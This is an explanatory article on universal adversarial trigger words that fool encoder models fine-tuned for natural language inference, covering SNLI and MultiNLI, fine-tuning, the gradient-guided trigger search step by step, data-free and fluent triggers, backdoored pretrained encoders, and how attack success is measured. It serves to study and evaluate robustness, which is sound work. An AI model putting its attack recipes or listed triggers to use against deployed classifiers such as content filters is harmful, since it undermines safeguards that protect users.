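# Robustness of fine-tuned encoder models to inserted trigger words in natural language inference

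## Natural language inference and how an encoder is fine-tuned for it

Natural language inference (NLI), called recognising textual entailment in older work, is the task of classifying the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Researchers use it chiefly to test sentence understanding. Encoder models such as BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, label roughly nine in ten test pairs correctly after training on several hundred thousand labelled examples. But inserting the same single word, called a trigger, in front of every hypothesis can make these models mislabel many of the pairs they had labelled correctly. Triggers work partly because of how people wrote the training data and how the models learn from it.

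### The three labels

The instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave to their crowd workers contain a compact example. The premise is "Two dogs are running through a field." Three hypotheses go with it:

- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

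Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, define a hypothesis as entailed if it must be true, or at least appropriate, whenever the premise is true. It contradicts the premise if it must then be false or inappropriate, and it is neutral otherwise. "Must" is looser here than in logic, because the workers who wrote the sentences followed phrases like "definitely correct" and "might be correct" and could use their knowledge of the world. For example, ordinary readers assume that a running dog is not sitting on a couch, although no rule of logic prevents it.

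Contradiction also needs a convention about what the sentences refer to. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if they describe the same event, but the pair is neutral if there were two boats. Bowman and colleagues noted that without the assumption of a shared event, only universal statements could produce contradictions, but with it, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court would contradict one about having a sandwich for lunch. The researchers therefore had both sentences describe the same photograph, which mostly settles what they refer to. Anyone who later inserts a word into a hypothesis needs the same convention to determine the correct label.

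### SNLI and MultiNLI

Two data sets dominate the work on trigger words. Bowman and colleagues built the first, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), from Flickr30k, an existing collection of about 160,000 photograph captions. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read captions without seeing the photographs and, for each one, wrote three new captions, one per label. This method keeps the three labels balanced, and it also means that every hypothesis in the corpus was written with a label in mind.

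Williams and colleagues found photo captions too narrow a source of premises, because captions describe concrete scenes in short sentences and seldom involve time, belief or modality. For their Multi-Genre corpus (MultiNLI), they took premises from ten kinds of written and spoken American English and had 387 workers write the hypotheses, again three per premise. The training data and the *matched* development and test sets draw on only five of these genres: fiction, government documents, *Slate* magazine articles, telephone conversations and travel guides. The *mismatched* development and test sets draw on the other five: the 9/11 Commission report, face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, non-fiction from Oxford University Press and short articles on linguistics.

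| | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 550,152 | 392,702 |
| Development pairs | 10,000 | 20,000 (half matched, half mismatched) |
| Test pairs | 10,000 | 20,000 (half matched, half mismatched) |
| Mean premise length in tokens | 14.1 | 22.3 |
| Individual labels that agree with the gold label | 89.0% | 88.7% |

The last row comes from a second round of labeling, in which four more workers labeled each development and test pair without seeing the author's label. A label chosen by at least three of the five people became the "gold" label. About 2% of pairs in each corpus had no such majority, and standard evaluations leave them out. Workers agreed least on neutral. In SNLI, Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, is 0.60 for neutral and 0.77 for contradiction.

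Training data got less scrutiny, and in MultiNLI each training label is the one the hypothesis's writer intended. Among the pairs that Williams and colleagues did check, most annotators chose a different label from the writer's in 5.6% of cases, so a model presumably learns from a similar share of doubtful labels.

The mismatched sets test whether a model copes with a new genre. They are little use for detecting whether it relies on habits that the hypothesis writers carried across genres, because the same pool of workers wrote for all ten genres under very similar instructions. A model that has learned those habits will do well on both the matched and mismatched sets.

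### What an encoder is

An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a list of vectors, one for each token, and does not generate text. A token is a word or part of a word, and BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. In each of the encoder's stacked layers, an operation called self-attention recomputes every token's vector as a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, with weights that depend on the vectors. In BERT, a token's vector reflects the words both before and after it, whereas in a GPT-style model it does not reflect the words after it.

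The base version of BERT has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters. The large version has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters.

Before any NLI training, an encoder goes through pretraining on unlabelled text. The encoders in the trigger literature differ mostly in this step:

- For BERT, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, selected 15% of the tokens in books and Wikipedia articles, masked most of them, and trained the network to recover the originals from the context on both sides, together with a second task of predicting whether one passage really followed another.
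- For RoBERTa, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept the masked-word task, dropped the passage task, varied the masks during training, and trained for longer in larger batches on 160 gigabytes of text where BERT had 16.
- For ELECTRA, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, had a small auxiliary network fill the masked positions with plausible words and trained the main network to detect, at every position, whether the token was original or a replacement.
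- For DeBERTa-v3, He, Gao and Chen (2021), in *DeBERTaV3*, combined ELECTRA's replacement-detection task with the attention mechanism of an earlier model, DeBERTa, which keeps a token's content and its position in separate vectors.

ELECTRA's auxiliary network has no role after pretraining. Researchers discard it and fine-tune only the detector.

### Fine-tuning, step by step

Fine-tuning turns the pretrained encoder into an NLI classifier. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe the usual procedure in *Training NLI Models Through Universal Adversarial Attack*.

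The encoder receives the premise and hypothesis as one sequence: a special classification token (CLS), the premise, a separator token, the hypothesis and a second separator. Attention runs over the whole sequence, so the two sentences interact in every layer, and a word added to the hypothesis can also change the vectors of the premise.

The classifier uses only one of the vectors that come out of the final layer, the one at the CLS position. Call it C. A small new layer converts it into three scores, or logits, one per label:

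z = WC + b

For a base-sized BERT, W is a table of 3 × 768 numbers and b is a list of 3, so together they add 2,307 new parameters to the 110 million pretrained ones. (Devlin and colleagues omit b from their formula, which makes only a trivial difference.) The model predicts the label with the highest logit.

For training, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

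p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + exp(z_3))

The cross-entropy loss is then −log p_y, where y is the correct label and the logarithm is natural.

Suppose the logits for a pair are 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37, which add up to 9.41. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04, which don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding. If the first label is correct, the loss is −log 0.79, or about 0.24. The loss would be 1.74 if the second label were correct and 3.24 if the third were, because it increases as the probability given to the correct label falls.

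The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is the label's probability, minus one if the label is correct. With the first label correct, the three derivatives here are −0.21, 0.18 and 0.04. A training step moves each logit in the opposite direction to its derivative, raising the first and lowering the other two. Backpropagation passes these derivatives back through W to C and then down through every layer to the token vectors, and the optimiser adjusts all the weights slightly. Fine-tuning in this sense changes the whole encoder as well as the 2,307 new parameters on top of it.

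Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, so in the example an inserted trigger word flips the prediction as soon as it closes the gap of 1.5 between the first and second logits, even if the new label is not a clear winner. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, so it is equally low whether the network reaches that probability by comparing the two sentences or by using a shortcut. Shortcuts are available because the hypotheses contain words that give away the label. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (Verma and Agarwal, 2024) takes this problem as its starting point.

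Fine-tuning settings vary little from study to study. Lin and colleagues used learning rates between 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, with the smallest for RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-v3-large. They trained for two or three epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) with 32 or 64 pairs per update. For BERT-base on MultiNLI, three epochs with batches of 32 take roughly 37,000 updates. Devlin and colleagues recommended similar settings: batches of 16 or 32, learning rates from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, and two to four epochs. They found that data sets of more than 100,000 examples are far less sensitive to the exact values than small ones. They also reported that any of their fine-tuning results can be reproduced in a few hours on one graphics processor, which is a large part of why academic groups can run robustness experiments on these models.

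### Clean accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified examples that a model classifies correctly, and it is the baseline for every attack result. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned six encoders on each corpus and obtained these figures, in per cent:

| Encoder | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 89.6 | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| BERT-large | 91.9 | 86.3 | 86.5 |
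| RoBERTa-base | 91.0 | 87.8 | 87.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.7 | 90.3 | 90.1 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 93.3 | 90.2 | 90.7 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 93.9 | 91.2 | 91.1 |

All of these are for the development sets, which many papers call validation sets. Williams and colleagues released MultiNLI's test pairs without labels, so researchers have to submit predictions to an online competition to get a test score.

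The figures look reproducible. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, independently fine-tuned the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa and got 86.0% and 90.0% on the matched set, within half a point of Lin and colleagues' results. For DeBERTa-v3-base, He and colleagues report 90.6%, against 90.2% in the table. Differences this small mean little, because with about 10,000 test pairs, sampling alone gives an accuracy near 90% a standard error of about 0.3 points.

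Much smaller encoders come close to BERT-base on SNLI. Verma and Agarwal trained ELECTRA-small, which has 14 million parameters, about an eighth as many as BERT-base. They used three epochs, batches of 256 and a limit of 128 tokens per pair. The model reached 88.98% accuracy, less than a point below BERT-base.

A system that always guessed the most frequent label would score 34.3% on the SNLI test set and 36.5% on MultiNLI's matched test set. Williams and colleagues tested ESIM, a recurrent network that was about the best available for SNLI in 2017, and it scored 86.7% and 72.3% on the same two sets. Pretrained encoders improved on ESIM by only a few points on SNLI but by well over ten on MultiNLI.

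Clean accuracy has little room left to improve. An individual SNLI annotator agrees with the gold label 89.0% of the time, even though that annotator's own vote helped to decide it. DeBERTa-v3-large agrees with it 93.9% of the time. The model may score higher because half a million training pairs teach it a good deal about how this particular crowd writes and labels sentences, which helps on a test set from the same crowd. Concluding that it reads better than people do would be a stretch. The near-identical scores in the matched and mismatched columns are consistent with the model having learned the crowd's habits, but also with genuine understanding that carries over to new genres, and clean accuracy can't distinguish the two.

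### Newer encoders and current uses

Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, updated the design with ModernBERT, which has versions with 149 and 395 million parameters. They trained it on 2 trillion tokens of web text, code and scientific writing, compared with 3.3 billion words for BERT. They kept the masked-word task but masked 30% of tokens instead of 15%, and they dropped the passage task. ModernBERT accepts inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for the older models, so a premise could in principle be a whole document.

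ModernBERT reduces the computation needed for long inputs by letting all tokens attend to one another only in every third layer. In the other layers, each token attends only to its neighbours within a 128-token window. This changes little for sentence-pair inference, since a typical SNLI pair has about 25 tokens, including special tokens, and fits inside the window. ModernBERT also keeps BERT's classification and separator tokens, so it can be fine-tuned in the same way as BERT.

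At the end of 2024, according to Warner and colleagues, encoders still did much of the routine work around large language models, such as finding documents for a chatbot to draw on, screening out toxic prompts, routing queries and classifying text. More than half of the 100 most downloaded models on the Hugging Face hub, the main public model repository, were encoders for document retrieval. The underlying model was often still the original BERT. The inference data sets also remain in use. Warner and colleagues evaluated ModernBERT on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that includes MultiNLI, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) uses the development sets of SNLI and MultiNLI to evaluate large language models. The attack experiments have used only older encoders. Lin and colleagues used BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3, and Verma and Agarwal used ELECTRA-small.

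## What a trigger word is and how it is found

A trigger can be a single word or a short fixed sequence of words. Most NLI studies take their formal definition from *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019), which also presents the search method that later studies reuse or adapt. Wallace and colleagues call these triggers universal because the attacker inserts the same words whatever the input is about.

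### The objective

The attacker chooses a target label, written ỹ, and looks for the trigger t that gives the lowest average loss for that label:

t* = argmin_t E_x [ L(ỹ, f(t; x)) ]

Here x is an input from the data set, f(t; x) is the model's output when the trigger t is placed before x, L is the cross-entropy loss, and E_x is the average over inputs. In NLI, the trigger goes before the hypothesis, and the premise is unchanged.

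This is the fine-tuning loss, except that it uses a wrong label and the attacker varies the trigger while the model's weights stay fixed. In the earlier example, the pair had logits 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, the first label was correct, and the loss for the second label was 1.74. If a trigger raised the second logit to 2.5 without changing the others, that loss would fall to 0.49 and the prediction would change to the second label. The attacker searches for a word that lowers the loss on average across pairs, so even a very good trigger can fail on some of them.

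Researchers usually run the search separately for each correct label. For example, they collect pairs whose correct label is entailment and look for a word that changes the model's predictions to contradiction or neutral. A word that pushes all predictions towards contradiction leaves most contradiction pairs correctly labelled, so accuracy can be near zero on one label without being near zero on the whole test set.

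The formula does not measure meaning, so a word scores well if it changes the prediction, even if a careful reader would say that it also changed the correct answer.

### Word substitution and backdoors

Many attacks on text classifiers tailor the change to each example. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which deletes each word of a sentence in turn to see which words matter most to the prediction. It then takes up to 50 near-synonyms for the most important word, discards those that change the part of speech or shift the sentence's meaning too far by an automatic measure, and queries the model with the rest. If none of them flips the prediction, TextFooler keeps the most damaging one and moves on to the next word. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proposed an attack that works similarly but takes its replacements from the words that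 a pretrained BERT predicts at that position.

Li and colleagues compared TextFooler and BERT-Attack on a BERT model fine-tuned on SNLI, using 1,000 test pairs and changing only the hypothesis. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0% under TextFooler and to 7.4% under BERT-Attack. TextFooler needed about 60 queries per pair and BERT-Attack needed 16. BERT-Attack changed 12.4% of the words, or about one word in a typical eight-word hypothesis.

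For almost every pair, some small substitution fools the model. A trigger with a similar effect would show more about the model's general tendencies, because one insertion would work on almost every pair. It would also be easier to use: once the attacker has used the model to find the word, anyone can paste it into a text without querying the model. However, substitution attacks include a check on meaning that the trigger objective lacks.

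In research on backdoors, a "trigger" is instead an arbitrary string that an attacker chooses and trains the model to react to. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, did this to pretrained encoders, including BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, before any fine-tuning. They trained the encoder to produce one preset vector at the CLS position whenever a string such as "cf" appeared in the text. A second part of the loss kept the outputs on clean text close to those of an untouched copy, so the tampering didn't show in normal use. Since the classification layer takes only the CLS vector as input, a classifier fine-tuned from such an encoder tends to give every text containing "cf" the same label.

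The triggers in the NLI studies are words that already strongly affect the output of a model trained normally on ordinary data. The attacker finds these words without tampering with the data or the training. They are therefore evidence about the data and the training procedure, whereas a backdoor trigger mostly reflects what an attacker planted.

### The search, step by step

Testing every word directly would be slow. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words and about 3,300 development pairs per label, an exhaustive search for a single-word trigger takes about 100 million predictions. Three-word triggers have too many combinations to test exhaustively. Wallace and colleagues therefore use the model's gradient to find promising words. Their method builds on HotFlip, which uses the gradient to estimate how swapping one token for another would change the loss.

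The vector with which a token enters the network is called its embedding. Backpropagation also yields the gradient g of the target label's loss with respect to the trigger's embedding e. For a single-word trigger, the search runs as follows:

1. Put the word "the" in front of every hypothesis in a batch.
2. Compute the loss for the target label and average its gradient with respect to e over the batch.
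3. For every word in the vocabulary, with embedding e′, compute the score (e′ − e)·g.
4. Take the words with the lowest scores (40 of them in the SNLI experiment), put each in front of the hypotheses and run the model to get its actual loss.
5. Keep the word with the lowest actual loss, and repeat with another batch until the word settles.

The score in step 3 comes from a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the loss as a straight-line function of the embedding:

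L(e′) ≈ L(e) + (e′ − e)·g

In an invented example with two-dimensional embeddings (real ones have hundreds of dimensions), the current word is at e = (0, 0) and the gradient is g = (0.5, −1.0). The loss falls as the first coordinate decreases or the second increases. A word at (−1, 1) scores −1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1.0) = −1.5, and a word at (−0.5, 0.2) scores −0.25 − 0.2 = −0.45. The first word ranks higher because its score is lower.

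That ranking can be wrong because the gradient gives the slope only at e, and replacing a word moves the embedding away from e. Suppose the current loss is 1.2. The estimate for the first word is then 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, which is impossible because cross-entropy is never negative. The true loss might be 0.1 or 2. The estimate for the second word, 0.75, is probably closer to the truth because that word lies much nearer to e. The score keeps improving with distance along any downhill direction, so the top of the list can easily fill with distant words, for which the linear estimate is unreliable. Only a forward pass, in which the model is run with the word inserted, can show which candidates work.

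When Wallace and colleagues attacked a sentiment classifier, checking more candidates at each step greatly improved the results. Starting from a different token gave similar results. Repeated random restarts also ended at similar losses, so they concluded that a model has several effective triggers. For triggers of more than one word, the search updates the positions from left to right and can keep several partial sequences at once, a technique called beam search. In classification, beam search helped little or not at all.

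Finding a trigger word takes little computation by current standards. The documentation for the researchers' code, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* page, gives a run time of a few minutes for most experiments on one consumer graphics card. The SNLI experiments can run without one.

The method also applies to encoders such as BERT, because they too look up a fixed embedding for each token before the first layer. After a swap, however, the new word pieces may form text that the tokenizer would divide differently. Wallace and colleagues had this problem when attacking GPT-2, a text-generating model. They turned the trigger back into text and tokenized it again after each replacement, and found that the issue rarely affected the search when triggers were short. Verma and Agarwal later used the method to build a test set for ELECTRA-small.

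### The 2019 experiment on SNLI

Wallace and colleagues attacked three models that are simpler than any fine-tuned encoder. The first is the recurrent network ESIM, and the second is decomposable attention, a smaller model that matches up the words of the two sentences. Both use GloVe vectors, which represent a word the same way in every sentence. The third is decomposable attention with ELMo vectors, which a recurrent language model computes from the context.

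For the search, the researchers averaged the gradients of the two GloVe models. They kept the ELMo model out of it, so the attack on that model is a transferred one. They searched on the development set and measured accuracy, in per cent, on the test set:

| Correct label | Inserted word | ESIM | Decomposable attention | Decomposable attention with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.49 | 89.46 | 90.88 |
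| | nobody | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| | *average fall over five triggers* | 88.69 | 88.96 | 90.25 |
| Neutral | none | 84.62 | 79.71 | 83.04 |
| | nobody | 0.53 | 8.45 | 13.61 |
| | *average fall over five triggers* | 80.85 | 63.66 | 64.07 |
| Contradiction | none | 86.31 | 84.80 | 85.17 |
| | joyously | 73.31 | 70.93 | 60.67 |
| | *average fall over five triggers* | 8.02 | 18.17 | 19.42 |

Each of the five most effective trigger words ("nobody", "never", "sad", "scared" and "championship") reduced all three models' accuracy on entailment pairs to about 1.5% or less.

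Trigger words also steer the model towards particular wrong labels. With "nobody" inserted, the decomposable attention model labelled 99.43% of entailment pairs as contradictions. This figure is based on every entailment pair in the test set, including the 2% that the model had already labelled as contradictions without a trigger. Inserting "championship" lowered accuracy by as much, but the model labelled 98.40% of the pairs as neutral.

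Trigger words had much less effect on contradiction pairs. On the decomposable attention model, "joyously" raised the share of contradiction pairs labelled neutral from 10.1% to 29.0%, while the share labelled entailment fell from 5.1% to almost zero. None of the five words the researchers list for contradiction increased that model's entailment predictions. They suspect that models tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and no fixed trigger can create that overlap for every pair.

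The trigger words degraded the ELMo model about as much as the two models used in the search, and slightly more than either on entailment and contradiction. This is a fairly mild test of transfer, though, because the ELMo model shares its architecture with one of those models and its training data with both.

The researchers report no random-word control on SNLI, which is the larger gap in the experiment. Any word placed in front of a complete sentence makes the hypothesis odd, and the reported results don't show how much accuracy the models would lose to an arbitrary word.

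### Searching without any data

The 2019 search uses real examples, about 3,000 per label for SNLI. An attacker who has obtained a model may not have its data. *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for real examples by first generating examples from the model itself.

The researchers start from a premise and a hypothesis that each consist of the word "the" repeated. They choose a label and replace the words one by one, using the same gradient score, until the model assigns that label with high confidence. Varying the length and starting words produces different artificial pairs, which they call class impressions. They then run the ordinary trigger search on these instead of real pairs. For SNLI, they generated 400 class impressions, whereas the original method uses about 9,000 real pairs.

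The artificial pairs are gibberish. The premise of one pair that the ESIM model classifies as entailment begins "gecko robed abroad teetotalers blonds". The triggers found with these pairs are still about as effective as those found with real data. For entailment pairs, both searches found "nobody", which cut ESIM's accuracy from 91% to 0.06%. The data-free search also found "no" and "mars", each of which cut accuracy to about 0.1%. For contradiction pairs, both searches found only weak triggers. The best trigger found with real data lowered ESIM's accuracy from 79% to 64%, and the best found without it lowered accuracy to 66%.

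Singla and colleagues also ran a version in which they generated only hypotheses, without premises. It worked equally well on entailment, where "monkeys", "zebras" and "cats" each reduced accuracy to below 1%. Since the search found these words without using premises, their effect on the model probably depends little on the premise.

Triggers from ESIM transferred unevenly to a decomposable attention model. With "nobody" inserted, that model's accuracy on entailment pairs was 0.18%, but with "whatsoever" it was 43%, compared with 0.6% for ESIM. On neutral pairs, accuracy with "orangutan" was 12% for ESIM and 75% for the other model. Single words can transfer almost perfectly or hardly at all, so an average over a few of them hides large differences.

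The attack is "data-free" in that the attacker needs no examples, but the attacker still needs the model's outputs and embedding layer, so the attack is white-box for the model being searched. The paper's only experiment on a fine-tuned encoder tested paraphrase detection. Three-word triggers lowered the accuracy of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, from 95% to 45% on one label and from 80.9% to 61.6% on the other.

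### Triggers that sound natural

Searches that optimize only the loss tend to return incoherent strings of words. The 2019 method produces three-word triggers like "alien spacecraft naked", which a human reader or a simple filter for rare words would catch. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, looked for triggers that read like ordinary English.

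Their method uses a text generator, pretrained on news text, to turn a list of random numbers into a phrase rather than choosing words directly. The researchers put the phrase in front of the hypotheses, compute the gradient of the model's loss, and pass it back through the generator to the random numbers. They then shift the numbers slightly so that the next phrase increases the loss. A limit on how far the numbers may move from their starting values keeps them in the range where the generator produces fluent text. After 1,000 steps from each of 256 starting points, they rank the resulting phrases by combining the classifier's accuracy under attack with the phrase's loss under GPT-2, which is low for text to which GPT-2 assigns high probability.

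They attacked an ESIM trained on SNLI and compared their triggers with those of the 2019 method at the same length. The table gives the three-word triggers and the model's test accuracy in per cent:

| Correct label | No trigger | Natural trigger | Accuracy | 2019 method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.76 | he was jailed | 0.06 | alien spacecraft naked | 0.00 |
| Neutral | 86.52 | there is no | 2.52 | spaceship cats zombies | 0.06 |
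| Contradiction | 79.83 | he could leave | 54.56 | humans possesses energies | 47.20 |

Requiring triggers to be fluent weakens the attack very little on entailment and neutral. It weakens the attack more on contradiction, which is again the hardest label to attack, although longer triggers had some success there. A five-word trigger from the 2019 method lowered contradiction accuracy to 13.44%. The method's eight-word trigger lowered it only to 23.02%, so the search evidently doesn't always find the best trigger of a given length.

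To check that the phrases sounded natural, Song and colleagues collected judgements on Amazon Mechanical Turk from five workers per item, for both NLI and sentiment analysis. Workers who compared a new trigger with a 2019 trigger, without any other text, picked the new one as more natural 78% of the time and the 2019 one 11% of the time. When the triggers stood in front of real text, the figures were 61% and 22%. Other workers judged whether a single text was natural. They accepted 83% of the unmodified texts, 44% of those with a new trigger and 23% of those with a 2019 trigger. The workers earned one cent per judgement, which gave them little incentive to read closely, but their ratings clearly separated the three groups. The new triggers are harder to spot than the old ones, but people still noticed something wrong about half the time.

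A fluent trigger also adds meaning to the text, which is a problem for NLI in particular. If someone puts "he was jailed" in front of "There are animals outdoors", the hypothesis includes a claim that a premise about two dogs in a field doesn't support, so a model that stops predicting entailment may be right.

Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, use a simpler method to find natural triggers. They keep the 2019 search but allow only three-word sequences that fit common grammatical patterns, such as adverb, adjective, noun, and penalise sequences that GPT-2 finds improbable. They tested this only on sentiment analysis, where one trigger for making the model classify positive reviews as negative was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". They report that accuracy on positive reviews fell from 91% to as low as 4%. But the phrase insults the film, so a reader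 might reasonably agree that a review beginning with it is no longer positive. Wallace and colleagues and Song and colleagues excluded sentiment words from their searches for this reason. The paper includes no human ratings of naturalness, and it cites nothing published after 2021, so the experiments may be several years old.

### "Random" words that nearly match optimised ones

Arockiaraj and colleagues do report results on SNLI, though only for simple baselines and for the 2019 method. Some of these figures look startling, because single words described as random do almost as much damage as words from the gradient search. The table gives accuracy in per cent on pairs with the stated correct label:

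| Correct label → target | No trigger | 2019 method | "Random" word | Hand-picked word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment → contradiction | 90.96 | mars: 0.12 | sisters: 0.60 | except: 5.14 |
| Entailment → neutral | 90.96 | joyously: 0.003 | zombie: 0.18 | spaghetti: 19.59 |
| Neutral → contradiction | 88.07 | cats: 2.63 | no: 3.52 | except: 41.24 |
| Neutral → entailment | 88.07 | mars: 1.42 | rats: 10.36 | because: 95.67 |
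| Contradiction → entailment | 79.53 | amusing: 66.08 | talents: 66.72 | because: 69.62 |
| Contradiction → neutral | 79.53 | joyously: 59.55 | festival: 66.08 | spaghetti: 89.75 |

(The figure for "joyously" on entailment must be a misprint, since one correct pair out of about 3,300 already makes 0.03%.)

The paper doesn't name the SNLI model, but there is strong evidence that it was ESIM. The three accuracies without a trigger match, to two decimal places, those that Song and colleagues report on the development set for a ready-made ESIM from AllenNLP, a software library. Arockiaraj and colleagues built on the code of Wallace and colleagues, which downloads pretrained AllenNLP models for its SNLI attack. Arockiaraj and colleagues also found that "nobody" reduces accuracy on entailment to 0.06%, as Singla and colleagues did for ESIM. These results are therefore about a recurrent network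 and don't measure how a fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa reacts to random words.

The words weren't simply random either. The researchers drew words at random from the vocabulary, inserted them, and selected among them by the model's loss. "Sisters" and "zombie" are winners of a contest. If one word in a hundred were a devastating trigger, a sample of 256 words would contain at least one of them 92% of the time, even though 99 words in a hundred were harmless. (The paper doesn't give the number of words drawn. The 256 is the number of candidates that Song and colleagues used in a similar test.)

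That similar test is more informative because it gives the number of attempts and covers longer triggers. Song and colleagues generated 256 random word sequences and kept the one that reduced ESIM's accuracy most. On entailment pairs, the best random three-word sequence reduced accuracy to 0.36% and the gradient search reduced it to 0.00%, so the gradient added almost nothing. On neutral pairs, the figures were 17.43% and 0.06%. On contradiction pairs with five-word sequences, they were 53.35% and 13.44%. The gradient helps most where triggers are scarce. Triggers for entailment pairs must be common in this model's vocabulary, since 256 random guesses were enough to find an effective one.

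The hand-picked words come closest to showing what happens without any search. Arockiaraj and colleagues thought of one or two words for each attack and kept the more effective one. Inserting "spaghetti" cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 91% to 20%. It also raised accuracy on contradiction pairs from 80% to 90%, so it seems to push predictions towards contradiction, although the researchers had chosen it to push them towards neutral. The table lists "Mars" as a trigger for both contradiction and entailment. The researchers report only how many pairs kept their correct label, so a low figure doesn't show that the model predicted the target label instead.

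A proper random-word control would insert words drawn at random, without selecting among them, and report the average accuracy. None of these studies does this for SNLI. Their results suggest that a great many words can severely damage ESIM's entailment predictions, but they don't show how much damage a typical word does.

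## Measuring accuracy on standard and adversarial test sets

One attack on one model can produce quite different figures, depending on what a study counts. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 entailment pairs correctly, and an attacker then inserts a trigger into all 100 hypotheses. The model still labels 25 of the 90 pairs correctly. It also gets 2 of the other 10 right, although it had misclassified them before. Five measures describe this result:

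| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| Accuracy under attack | (25 + 2) / 100 | 27% |
| Drop | 90 − 27 | 63 points |
| Relative reduction | 63 / 90 | 70% |
| Attack success rate | 65 / 90 | 72% |

Readers can easily confuse a drop in percentage points with a relative reduction. Aspillaga and colleagues print relative reductions beside their accuracies, so the 28.5 next to one RoBERTa result is a 28.5% reduction, or a drop of 25.7 points from 90.0%.

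The attack success rate here covers only the pairs that the model had right before the attack, since the attacker can't break the others. It is slightly higher than the relative reduction because the two newly correct answers raise accuracy under attack but don't undo any of the 65 failures. If C is clean accuracy, D is the drop and R is the share of all examples that change from wrong to right, then:

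attack success rate = (D + R) / C

In the example, this is (63 + 2) / 90. Papers that report only accuracies don't give R, but it must be between 0 and 100 − C. A reader who knew only the two accuracies, 90% and 27%, could therefore work out that the success rate was between 70% and 81%.

Studies also define eligible examples differently. If all 100 pairs are eligible and every wrong answer counts as a success, the success rate is 73%, counting 8 pairs that the model got wrong both times. If the attacker wants the model to predict contradiction, and 60 of the 65 failures are contradictions, the success rate is 60/90, or 67%.

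### Splitting by label

Overall accuracy can hide how a trigger changes a model's predictions. If a trigger makes the model predict contradiction for every example, its accuracy on a test set with three equally common labels is 33%, the same as random guessing.

Weaker triggers are easier to miss. If a trigger lowers entailment accuracy from 90% to 60% and raises contradiction accuracy from 90% to 100%, overall accuracy falls by less than 7 points, even though the model has lost at least a third of its correct entailment answers. Reporting accuracy for each correct label shows this loss, and a table of correct labels against predicted labels also shows which incorrect labels the model predicted.

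### Random words, and average and worst triggers

The drop in accuracy from a trigger combines the effect of the particular word with the effect of inserting any word in that position. A random-word control separates the two. If a trigger lowers accuracy from 90% to 27%, and randomly drawn words lower it to 80% on average, then 10 of the 63 points come from inserting any word. If random words lower it to 35%, the search for a trigger has added only 8 points, and the main finding is that the model is not robust to insertions. The random words need to go in the same position as the trigger and match it in length.

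Papers that test several triggers may report the average result or the result for the worst trigger. The two can differ noticeably, as they did for ESIM on contradiction pairs. The average describes a typical successful search, while the worst trigger is closer to what a determined attacker would use. However, the worst trigger's apparent harm depends partly on how many triggers the researchers tried. Researchers also need to choose the worst trigger on one set of examples and measure its effect on another, because otherwise the measured effect will partly reflect chance.

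An attacker who can choose a different trigger word for each example does even more damage than one who must use the same universal trigger on all of them. If two triggers fool a model on opposite halves of the examples, either one alone leaves accuracy at 50%, but using the better one for each example reduces it to zero. Aspillaga and colleagues' question-answering experiments show the size of this effect. They added a decoy sentence to the passage that contained the answer. RoBERTa-large gave exactly the right answer to 85.8% of questions without a decoy and to 70.3% with one decoy per question. When the researchers generated several decoys per question and kept the one that most misled BERT-large, RoBERTa-large's score fell to 66.0%. It fell to 61.5% when they kept the one that most misled RoBERTa-large itself.

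### The stress tests

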